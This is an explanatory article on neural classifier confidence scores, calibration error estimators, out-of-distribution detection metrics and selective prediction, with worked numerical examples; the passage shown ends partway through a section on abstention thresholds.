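# Calibration, selective prediction and confidence ranking in neural classifiers, and whether they predict the detection of unfamiliar inputs

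## What a classifier's confidence is used for

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class on a fixed list. It might label a photograph with an animal or a scan with a diagnosis. A neural classifier does this with a neural network, a series of simple numerical operations whose settings are learned from labelled examples. It usually gives each answer a confidence, a number that users take as a guide to how far to trust the answer. They may read this number as the probability that the answer is right, withhold answers with low confidence, or treat low confidence as a sign that the input is unlike anything in the training data. The first two uses are fairly easy to test but the third is not, so it would help if a classifier that did well on the first two could also be relied on for the third.

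### From an input to a confidence score

A network trained on photographs of cats, dogs and horses receives each photograph as a grid of pixel values. Successive layers turn the grid into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer combines the features into one raw output per class, called a logit. A logit can be any real number, and a higher one means that the features count more strongly towards that class.

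The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The resulting probabilities are positive and sum to one. The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the softmax confidence.

The table below shows how the network might respond to three photographs: a clear one of a dog, one of something small and furry half hidden behind a sofa, and one of a car. The logits are invented, but the other columns are calculated from them.

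| Photograph | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Prediction | Softmax confidence | Entropy | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 4, 9, 2 | dog | 0.992 | 0.05 | 9 | 9.01 |
| Half-hidden animal | 6, 5.6, 1 | cat | 0.596 | 0.70 | 6 | 6.52 |
| Car | −1, 0, 4 | horse | 0.976 | 0.13 | 4 | 4.02 |

The classifier labels the car a horse with 97.6% confidence, far higher than its confidence for the half-hidden animal. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. The car's logits are all low, but the one for horse is four above the next highest, so horse gets most of the probability. The three probabilities must also sum to one, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these".

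Softmax confidence is only one possible confidence score. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, define such a score as any function that quantifies confidence in the prediction and puts inputs in order, which leaves room for numbers that are not probabilities at all. A few alternatives recur in the literature:

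- Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes, so here a low value means high confidence.
- The maximum logit is the largest raw output before softmax; Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed it because softmax confidence also drops on familiar images whose exact class is hard to tell.
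- Energy, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed for this purpose, is $-\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, and its negative serves as the confidence score.
- Distance in feature space compares the input's features with those of the training data, for instance with the nearest class average or, as *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes, with the *k*-th nearest neighbour.

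In the table, the maximum logit and the negative energy both correctly rank the car last. Liu and colleagues report a similar case from a real network. Their network, trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles), gave a softmax confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 to a photographed house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Both scores can still fail. If the car's horse logit had been 7 instead of 4, both would have ranked the car above the half-hidden animal, as softmax confidence does.

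### Three uses, and what it takes to test them

A classifier's confidence can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the predictions made with about 80% confidence are right. Confidence can also be used to decide when the classifier should abstain, which is called selective prediction. The operator picks a threshold, say 0.9, lets the classifier answer when its confidence is above it, and sends the remaining photographs to a person. This works if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, even if the confidences are not calibrated. Halving every confidence would ruin calibration, but if the threshold were halved too, the same photographs would go to a person.

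Both can be tested using only familiar data. The tester holds back some labelled photographs of cats, dogs and horses from training, runs the classifier on them, and records each score and whether the answer was right. These records are enough to compute calibration error, the measures of abstention (selective risk and coverage) and the measure of ranking (error AUROC).

Flagging unfamiliar inputs also depends on a threshold, but the held-back photographs show only cats and dogs, so they can't be used to measure what score a car gets. The tester has to add unfamiliar inputs, and the result depends on which ones. *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) uses only the training classes to measure accuracy, likelihood and calibration error, but uses classes left out of training to measure detection. It sets the threshold so that about 5% of familiar validation images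 are wrongly flagged as unfamiliar. This fixes the rate of false alarms in advance, but measuring the share of unfamiliar images that the threshold misses requires a sample of such images.

A score that works for one use might still work for another. Galil and colleagues note that a classifier always misclassifies an input from a class it never trained on, because it can only answer with the classes it has. A score that puts wrong answers low might therefore be expected to put the car low as well. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this confuses uncertainty about which known label applies with uncertainty about whether the input belongs with the training data at all. In their example, a cat-dog classifier may confidently label an airplane if the airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs. The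 half-hidden animal is the converse case, where low confidence is appropriate even though the photograph is ordinary. How often this happens with real networks and inputs is an empirical question.

### What counts as unfamiliar

In-distribution inputs come from the same population of inputs and classes as the training data, and out-of-distribution inputs come from outside it. An input can fall outside it by belonging to a new class, as the car does (semantic shift), or by belonging to a known class under changed conditions, such as blur or another camera (covariate shift). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detection methods, counts a car as out-of-distribution for an animal classifier but a blurry dog as in-distribution, since the right answer is still "dog". *COOkeD* (2025) follows the same rule, on the grounds that the classifier should cope with changed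 conditions. Below, "unfamiliar" means a new class unless stated otherwise.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, describe a line of work that rejects this rule and uses the detector to catch any input the model gets wrong, whether or not its class is familiar. They also give an example where the boundary between familiar and new classes is unclear. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, so a cat could count as either a new class or a slightly unusual animal.

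Detectors respond both to new classes and to changed conditions, which matters when interpreting their results. Yang and colleagues selected 31,807 images from 637 new classes, all from the same parent collection as ImageNet-1K (the standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes), so that little besides the class would differ. Recent detectors were more sensitive to changed conditions than to new classes. Zooming a photograph of an ostrich did not change the prediction, but it moved the image down the ranking by almost 40% under two of the detectors. A detector can therefore look good at finding new classes when it is responding to a difference in photographic style.

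Researchers also sort new classes by difficulty. Near out-of-distribution inputs closely resemble the training classes, as a wolf would for the animal classifier, and far ones, like the car, do not. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use two other collections of small object photographs as near inputs, and a mixture of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far inputs. The earlier version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), states that its near sets differ from the training data only in class while its far sets also differ visibly in style, so a detector may score well on far inputs partly because of style. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to separate near from far by meaning for ImageNet's thousand classes, so they separated them by how well existing detectors performed, which makes near inputs on that benchmark harder partly by definition.

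Unfamiliar inputs can be very hard to detect when they resemble a known class. The viceroy butterfly is not an ImageNet class, but it looks almost exactly like the monarch, which is. Galil and colleagues tested 525 ImageNet classifiers, and every one labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs.

### Measuring detection

The usual measure is detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Suppose four familiar photographs score 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50. The familiar photographs score higher than three, three, two and one of the unfamiliar ones, respectively. That is nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives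 1.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but anyone running a classifier has to choose one. The false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, so a lower value is better. Suppose the two lowest scores among twenty familiar photographs are 0.55 and 0.62. A threshold of 0.62 lets through nineteen of the twenty, or 95%. If four out of ten unfamiliar photographs also score 0.62 or more, the FPR@95 is 40%.

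This definition treats familiar inputs as the positives, as Liu and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but FPR@95 generally differs, so FPR@95 figures are not comparable between them.

Changing the confidence score can also affect FPR@95 and AUROC differently. On the CIFAR-10 network of Liu and colleagues, replacing softmax confidence with energy cut the average FPR@95 over six unfamiliar sets from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On house numbers, FPR@95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, while AUROC fell slightly from 91.9% to 91.0%.

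Neither measure reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are. In a set of 1,000 photographs of animals and 10 of cars, the threshold from the example above flags 50 of the animals and 6 of the cars, so only about one in nine flagged photographs shows a car.

The failures illustrated by the half-hidden animal and the car are both common, at least in ImageNet classifiers with scores computed from the logits. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet-1K with unfamiliar images, using softmax confidence, maximum logit, energy and entropy as scores, and the average FPR@95 was above 60%. The AUROC was only around 0.6 when they compared images from new classes with familiar images that show several objects, where more than one label is correct.

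### One baseline for two problems

The idea that a single score could serve for errors and unfamiliar inputs alike goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing how to evaluate it. The proposal was very simple. Take a trained network, leave it as it is, and use softmax confidence for both jobs. Hendrycks and Gimpel computed one AUROC for right against wrong answers on familiar test data (error AUROC) and another for familiar against unfamiliar inputs. Some of their results, in percent:

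| Training data | Error AUROC | Unfamiliar inputs | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93 | Photographs of scenes | 95 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 87 | Photographs of scenes | 91 |
| Handwritten digits | 97 | Letters in typefaces | 85 |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 89 | 5 other newsgroup topics | 75 |
| Newswire, parts of speech | 96 | Tweets | 80 |
| Newswire, parts of speech | 96 | Weblogs | 61 |

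Every figure is above chance, which was the main claim. Softmax confidence has been the standard baseline since then, and nearly a decade later Li and colleagues still describe it as highly competitive.

The two columns do not put the classifiers in the same order, though. The digit classifier and the newswire tagger rank their own errors best, but both are worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than the two photograph classifiers. This is weak evidence, since the network, the task and the unfamiliar data all change from row to row. The last two rows also test changed conditions more than new classes, because a noun in a weblog is still a noun. Hendrycks and Gimpel call the weblog examples atypically close to the training data.

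The paper also contains an early warning against reading the score as a probability. The digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which makes no sense as a probability of being right. Confidence still detected the noise with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits mostly scored higher. The scores ranked inputs usefully even though they were badly wrong as probabilities, and a network could presumably also have well-calibrated scores that rank inputs poorly.

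Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that one confidence score can, to some extent, detect both a classifier's errors and unfamiliar inputs. Whether a classifier that is better at one task is also better at the other is a separate question. Testing it requires classifiers that share the same classes and face the same unfamiliar inputs. These can be several classifiers, or one network with several confidence scores or training methods, ranked by calibration error, selective risk or error AUROC on familiar data only. The question is whether any of these rankings predicts their ranking by detection AUROC on new classes, near or far, and whether it still does so among classifiers of equal accuracy.

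## How calibration is measured

A test of calibration can cover all three probabilities from the cat, dog and horse network, or only the largest. Write $p_k(X)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$ on a random input $X$, $p(X)$ for the whole list, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted one. The literature uses three definitions, which differ in how much of the list they cover:

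- Top-label calibration concerns only the prediction: $P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \max_k p_k(X) = s) = s$ for every confidence $s$.
- Class-wise (or marginal) calibration takes each class in turn: $P(Y = k \mid p_k(X) = s) = s$ for every $k$ and $s$. Of all the photographs that get a probability of 0.3 for dog, 30% should show dogs, whatever the classifier predicted.
- Full-distribution (or canonical) calibration takes the list as a whole: $P(Y = k \mid p(X) = q) = q_k$ for every $k$ and every list $q$. Of the photographs that get exactly 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for horse, 60% should show cats, 30% dogs and 10% horses.

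Full-distribution calibration implies the other two, but top-label calibration implies neither of the others. Suppose a classifier labels equal numbers of photographs as cats and dogs, always with a confidence of 0.8, and is correct for 70% of the cat labels and 90% of the dog labels. It is correct 80% of the time overall, so its top-label calibration is perfect, but the photographs it gives a cat probability of 0.8 are cats only 70% of the time.

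Measuring only top-label calibration is not enough when someone acts on the smaller probabilities. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnosis system that reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something else. Top-label calibration covers only the 50%, although the patient may care most about the 10%.

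Most studies of neural networks nevertheless report the top-label form, which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes as slightly weaker but more practical. However many classes there are, this form uses only the confidence in the predicted class and whether that prediction was right. Full-distribution calibration is much harder to estimate because, as *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) explains, it depends on the predicted probabilities for all the classes, and a classifier with many classes rarely outputs nearly the same set of probabilities twice. Below, "calibration" means the top-label form unless stated otherwise.

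### The reliability diagram and ECE

A confidence value such as 0.8137 may occur only once in a test set, and a single result can't show whether predictions with that confidence are right 81.37% of the time. Researchers usually group predictions with similar confidence into bins. Meteorologists were already doing this in 1920 with tables of rain forecasts, according to *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024). A reliability diagram plots such a table, with a bar for each bin. The bar's height is the share of correct answers, and a diagonal line marks where accuracy equals confidence. Bars below the diagonal indicate that the classifier is overconfident, and bars above it indicate that it is underconfident.

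Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. With $n$ predictions, of which $n_b$ fall into bin $b$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of right answers in the bin and $\text{conf}_b$ is the mean confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses this as its main measure, with bins of equal width, and also describes the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin rather than the average. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, follow its choice of 15 bins, as do many others.

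Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions with confidences 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50, and gets the fourth, seventh and tenth wrong. The table shows ECE computed twice, first with the six most confident predictions in one bin and the other four in a second, and then with five bins of two.

| Bin | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of predictions | Gap × share |
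|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.910 | 0.833 | 0.077 | 0.6 | 0.046 |
| 0.70 to 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.4 | 0.040 |
| **ECE, two bins** | | | | | **0.086** |
| 0.99, 0.97 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.020 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| 0.95, 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.500 | 0.425 | 0.2 | 0.085 |
| 0.85, 0.80 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.175 | 0.2 | 0.035 |
| 0.70, 0.65 | 0.675 | 0.500 | 0.175 | 0.2 | 0.035 |
| 0.55, 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
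| **ECE, five bins** | | | | | **0.164** |

The predictions are the same, but the ECE has almost doubled. With two bins, the wrong answer at 0.90 shares a bin with five right ones, and the gaps between confidence and correctness partly cancel. With five bins, it shares a bin with only one right answer, so accuracy in that bin drops to 50%.

The extra error measured with five bins instead of two may come from the small size of the bins rather than from the classifier. A bin with two predictions can only have an accuracy of 0, 0.5 or 1, so the bin with a mean confidence of 0.825 has a gap of at least 0.175 however good the classifier is. The last column below gives the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same confidences, where the prediction at 0.99 has a 99% chance of being right, the one at 0.97 a 97% chance, and so on, each independently of the others.

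| Bins | ECE of the ten predictions | Average ECE if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Top six and bottom four | 0.086 | 0.142 |
| Five bins of two | 0.164 | 0.192 |
| Fifteen of equal width | 0.334 | 0.279 |

In the first two rows, the ten predictions do better than a perfectly calibrated classifier would on average. In the third row, seven of the ten predictions are alone in their bins, and the ECE is large in both columns. Ten predictions are far too few to show whether this classifier is calibrated.

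### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

Binning can make the measured error too small or too large. It is too small when a classifier is overconfident in one part of a bin and underconfident in another, because the two average out. Kumar and colleagues prove that with unlimited data a binned estimate never exceeds the true calibration error and can be far below it. They construct a case, for any fixed set of bins, where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

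They also looked for the effect in a real ImageNet classifier with 64.3% accuracy, whose confidences they had already recalibrated. They measured calibration error as the root of the mean squared gap rather than the mean absolute gap. On 25,000 images, the error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Noise in small bins can also raise the measured error, so the increase alone doesn't show how much error the coarse bins had hidden.

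That noise can make the estimate too large. A bin's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by chance, and taking the absolute gap between accuracy and confidence turns chance differences in either direction into positive error. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this effect by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. For each of ten image classifiers, they fitted one smooth curve to how often each confidence occurs and another to how accuracy varies with confidence. They calculated the true calibration error from these curves, then compared it with estimates from artificial test sets drawn from the same curves.

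The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated classifiers, because their true error is zero and the estimate can't go below that. This is a problem because researchers mostly use ECE to compare methods meant to bring the error close to zero. Roelofs and colleagues used standard ECE to select the best of three recalibration methods for each of the ten networks. The result matched the selection based on their best estimate of the true error for only three networks.

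In their simulations, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 predictions, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. These figures are only a rough guide, because the simulated confidences were spread evenly between 0 and 1, unlike those of most image classifiers. Still, the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a difference of one percentage point in ECE between two CIFAR-10 classifiers deserves little weight unless the study also reports how uncertain that difference is.

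### Better bins and corrections

The simplest fix is equal-mass binning, which puts the same number of predictions in each bin. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 make most of their predictions with very high confidence, so equal-width bins put most of the test set in the top bin and leave the others nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tried. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where confidences are more spread out.

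To choose the number of bins, Roelofs and colleagues propose starting with two equal-mass bins and adding more for as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next more confident one. They assume that a sensible classifier is at least as accurate when it is more confident, so a dip in accuracy is probably noise. For the ten predictions, this rules out five bins, because accuracy runs 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 from the least to the most confident bin. With this rule, choosing a recalibration method by ECE gave the right one for seven of the ten networks instead of three. The assumption could fail, though, for a classifier whose most confident answers really are less reliable, which is a fault a tester would want to find.

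Another approach keeps the bins and subtracts the error that chance alone would produce. Kumar and colleagues studied a correction from meteorology for the squared version of the error:

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_b(1-\text{acc}_b)}{n_b - 1}\right]$$

The subtracted term estimates how much a bin's accuracy varies by chance. For the ten predictions in five bins, the squared error is 0.049 before the correction and −0.101 after it. A true squared error can't be negative, but the corrected estimate is negative here because the gaps are smaller than chance would typically produce, which agrees with the comparison above. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of samples required is proportional to the number of bins for the uncorrected estimate and to its square root for the corrected one.

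In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the corrected estimator did better for perfectly calibrated classifiers, and the rule for choosing bins did better for realistic ones, particularly with few samples. They consider the choice between the two minor, because both, with equal-mass bins, were clearly better than standard ECE.

### Smoothing instead of binning

Another objection is that ECE, by definition, can jump when the outputs barely change. For example, a classifier that gives cat a probability of 0.5 for every photograph has a calibration error of zero on a set with equal numbers of cats and dogs. If its output rises to 0.501 for every cat and falls to 0.499 for every dog, the error jumps to 0.499, because every photograph at 0.501 is a cat and every photograph at 0.499 is a dog. Binned ECE also jumps with ten equal-width bins, because 0.5 is the edge of a bin, but it stays at zero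 with fifteen, because both outputs fall in the same bin.

Błasiok and Nakkiran avoid such jumps by replacing bins with a weighted average. Around each confidence value $t$, they average the differences between outcome (1 or 0) and confidence, giving nearby predictions more weight according to a bell curve. They then add up the sizes of these averages over all $t$:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int \Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[K_\sigma(t, f)\,(y - f)\bigr]\Bigr|\,dt$$

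Here $f$ is the confidence, $y$ the outcome and $K_\sigma$ the bell curve, whose width is $\sigma$. The width matters as much as the number of bins does for ECE, but the user doesn't choose it. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains, the method finds the width that equals the resulting error, so a badly calibrated classifier gets more smoothing than a well-calibrated one. The result, SmoothECE, indicates roughly how far the confidences would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated.

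SmoothECE values are harder to compare with older results when the smoothing width is chosen automatically. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) therefore fixes the width at 0.05, which makes SmoothECE behave much like ECE with bins of that width but somewhat weakens its guarantees.

It isn't clear how much the jumps in ECE matter for ordinary classifiers. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) introduced another smoothed measure, which adds noise to the logits, and compared it with binned ECE on pre-trained image classifiers. The two measures gave similar values. Chidambaram et al. call these experiments initial, but the result suggests that studies with large test sets may have reached reasonable conclusions with plain ECE. It gives less reassurance about studies with small test sets, where the errors in ECE come from chance rather than from the jumps.

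### Estimators from 2026

No estimator of calibration error can be accurate for every possible classifier and population. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state a version of this result for the squared error of yes-or-no predictions. If the confidences range over an interval around some value $c$, then for any estimator there is a population on which its average estimate is off by at least $c(1-c)/2$, or 0.125 when $c = 0.5$, however large the sample. This is because exact confidences almost never repeat, so the data cannot show the accuracy at one particular value unless nearby values have similar accuracy, and every estimator relies on some assumption of this kind.

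Chatterjee and Barber make the assumption without using bins or a smoothing width. They sort the predictions by confidence, take each outcome minus its confidence, $r_i = y_i - f_i$, and multiply each difference by the next one in the list:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} r_i\, r_{i+1}$$

If the classifier is overconfident in some range, neighbouring differences there tend to be negative together, so their products tend to be positive. If it is calibrated, the differences vary independently around zero and the products average out. Squares of single differences would not average out, because a square is positive even when the difference is due to chance. For the ten predictions, the sum is −0.060, so this method also gives no sign of miscalibration.

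The rankECE measure is, on average, no larger than the true squared calibration error. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as long as accuracy doesn't change sharply between neighbouring confidences. Chatterjee and Barber found rankECE closer to the true value than binning across a wide range of settings. It covers only yes-or-no outcomes, which is enough for top-label calibration.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a correction could improve the confidences, an approach that also works for the full distribution. It fits a correction on four fifths of the test set, measures the improvement on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been held out once. A poor correction achieves less improvement than is possible, so the estimate is too low on average.

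To test it they needed classifiers with a known calibration error. They took the outputs of 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers for tabular data, fitted a model of how the true labels depend on those outputs, and drew new labels from that model. Some of the results:

- For the absolute error with two classes, plain ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the default version of V-ECE. Most methods that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials.
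- For three or more classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators on the full-distribution error. The only earlier method in the comparison, a smoothing estimator from *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (2022), overestimated in 99% of trials.
- V-ECE still missed a good deal with three or more classes. Its typical estimate was 72% of the true absolute error and only 30% of the true squared error.

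They also checked whether the estimates ranked the eight classifiers for each dataset correctly, which matters when comparing classifiers. V-ECE ranked them best for the multiclass errors. For the absolute error with two classes, methods that fit and measure on the same data did better despite their bias, presumably because a bias that is similar for all eight classifiers doesn't change their order. The case against binned ECE is therefore weaker for ranking classifiers by top-label calibration than for estimating the size of the error. The data were tabular, with at most 26 classes, so the results may not carry over to image networks with a thousand classes.

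### The Brier score and log loss

Two older measures avoid bins by scoring each prediction separately. For a confidence $f$ and an outcome $y$ (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), the Brier score is the average of $(f - y)^2$. Log loss is the average of $-\ln f$ over right answers and $-\ln(1-f)$ over wrong ones. Lower is better for both. They differ most for confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the log loss sum, and a wrong answer at exactly 1 makes log loss infinite. Both have multiclass versions. Brier's original score adds the squared differences over all classes, and log loss takes $-\ln$ of the probability given to the true class.

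Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected Brier score for reporting $f$ is

$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2 = (f-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $f = q$. The plain absolute difference $|f - y|$ lacks this property. With $q = 0.7$, honestly reporting 0.7 gives an expected difference of 0.42, while claiming certainty gives 0.30, so the measure would reward overconfidence.

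The term $(f-q)^2$ is a calibration error, but the rest of the formula has nothing to do with calibration. Grouping predictions that have the same confidence splits the whole score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\text{acc}_b - \text{acc})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

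Here $\text{acc}$ is the overall accuracy. Reliability is the squared calibration error, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on $\text{acc}$, so two classifiers can have different Brier scores just because one is more accurate. In weather forecasting, by contrast, uncertainty depends only on the weather and is the same for every forecaster. Log loss and all other proper scores also split into a calibration error and a remainder.

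The table applies the formula to four invented classifiers. Galil and colleagues use the last two as examples of models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level.

| Classifier | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time, always reports 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Right 90% of the time, always reports 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
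| Right 95% of the time, always reports 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Right 40% of the time, reports 0.60 when right and 0.40 when wrong | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.160 |

Only the classifier in the first row is calibrated, but its Brier score is more than twice that of the classifier that is always certain. The always-certain classifier is overconfident, but its higher accuracy more than makes up for this. A low Brier score therefore doesn't show that a model is well calibrated. Conversely, *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) notes that a model can be calibrated even if its expected score is far from that of the true probabilities.

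### What a calibration figure leaves out

The first and third classifiers in the table have an ECE of zero because they always report their average accuracy. Reporting the same confidence every time requires no knowledge of the individual photograph, and the user can't use it to tell a doubtful answer from a safe one. Changing all ten confidences in the earlier example to 0.70 would also bring ECE to zero, but the Brier score would rise from 0.194 to 0.210 because the original confidences carried some information about which answers were right.

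A classifier that always gives the same probabilities can be perfectly calibrated, so better estimators of calibration error won't reveal that its predictions are uninformative. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that SmoothECE also looks good for such a model. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) addresses this problem by plotting calibration together with sharpness, a measure of how informative the predictions are. It finds that some recalibration methods are hard to compare using smoothed diagrams that omit sharpness.

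The last classifier in the table has the opposite problem. It is wrong more often than right and its confidences are badly calibrated, but it reports 0.60 whenever it is right and 0.40 whenever it is wrong, so an investor who ignored every prediction at 0.40 would never act on a wrong one. With the classifier that always reports 0.95, the same investor would have a 5% risk of being wrong on every trade, yet that classifier has the better ECE, Brier score and log loss. Only the resolution term is better for the last classifier. Relabelling 0.60 as 1 and 0.40 as 0 would make its confidences perfect, but no relabelling could make a constant confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

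## How abstention and ranking are measured

Abstaining helps only if the answers a classifier withholds are wrong more often than the ones it gives. How much it helps also depends on how much worse a mistake is than an abstention, and the earliest treatment of the problem started from that comparison.

### When a classifier should abstain

C. K. Chow worked out the rule in 1957, in a paper on character recognition. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and an abstention costs $d$, which might be the price of having a person look at the photograph. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it costs $1-p$ on average. The classifier should therefore answer when $1-p < d$, or

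$$p > 1-d$$

If correcting a mislabelled photograph costs €4 and a human check costs €1, then $d$ is 0.25 and the classifier should answer whenever $p$ is above 0.75.

Chow's rule needs the true probability, which a network's confidence matches only if the network is calibrated. In the calibration example, the ten predictions had confidences from 0.99 down to 0.50, and the fourth, seventh and tenth were wrong. A threshold of 0.75 accepts the first six, one of which is wrong, and sends the other four photographs to a person. With a penalty of 1 for each error and 0.25 for each photograph sent to a person, the total is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. Accepting only the first three would have reduced the total to 1.75. With ten predictions this difference could easily be due to chance, but an operator with a large labelled set can find the threshold with the lowest total penalty by trying them all, whether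 or not the network is calibrated.

Often the costs themselves are the difficulty. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask the reader to imagine setting a price on an autopilot handing control back to the driver. They prefer an approach that El-Yaniv and Wiener set out in 2010, which needs no costs. It treats abstention as a selection function $g$, which is 1 for inputs that the classifier answers and 0 for the rest, and describes the result with two numbers:

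$$\text{coverage} = P(g(X) = 1), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P(\hat{Y} \neq Y \mid g(X) = 1)$$

At a threshold of 0.80, the classifier answers six of the ten inputs, a coverage of 60%, and gets one of those six wrong, a selective risk of 17%. The operator can fix one of these measures, for example by allowing errors in at most 1% of answers, and look for the best value of the other.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

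An operator with a target error rate could lower the threshold on a labelled set as long as the observed error rate stays within the target, but the observed rate may be low by luck. If the target were 20%, the ten predictions would permit a threshold of 0.80. But a classifier that got half of the inputs above that threshold wrong would still make at most one mistake in six about 11% of the time.

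Geifman and El-Yaniv replace the observed rate with an upper bound. If $k$ of $n$ accepted answers are wrong, the bound is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ mistakes or fewer when the true error rate is $b$. If the true rate were higher than $b$, a result this good would have a probability below $\delta$. For one mistake in six answers and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 58%. For the first three answers, all correct, it is 63%, because three answers provide less evidence than six.

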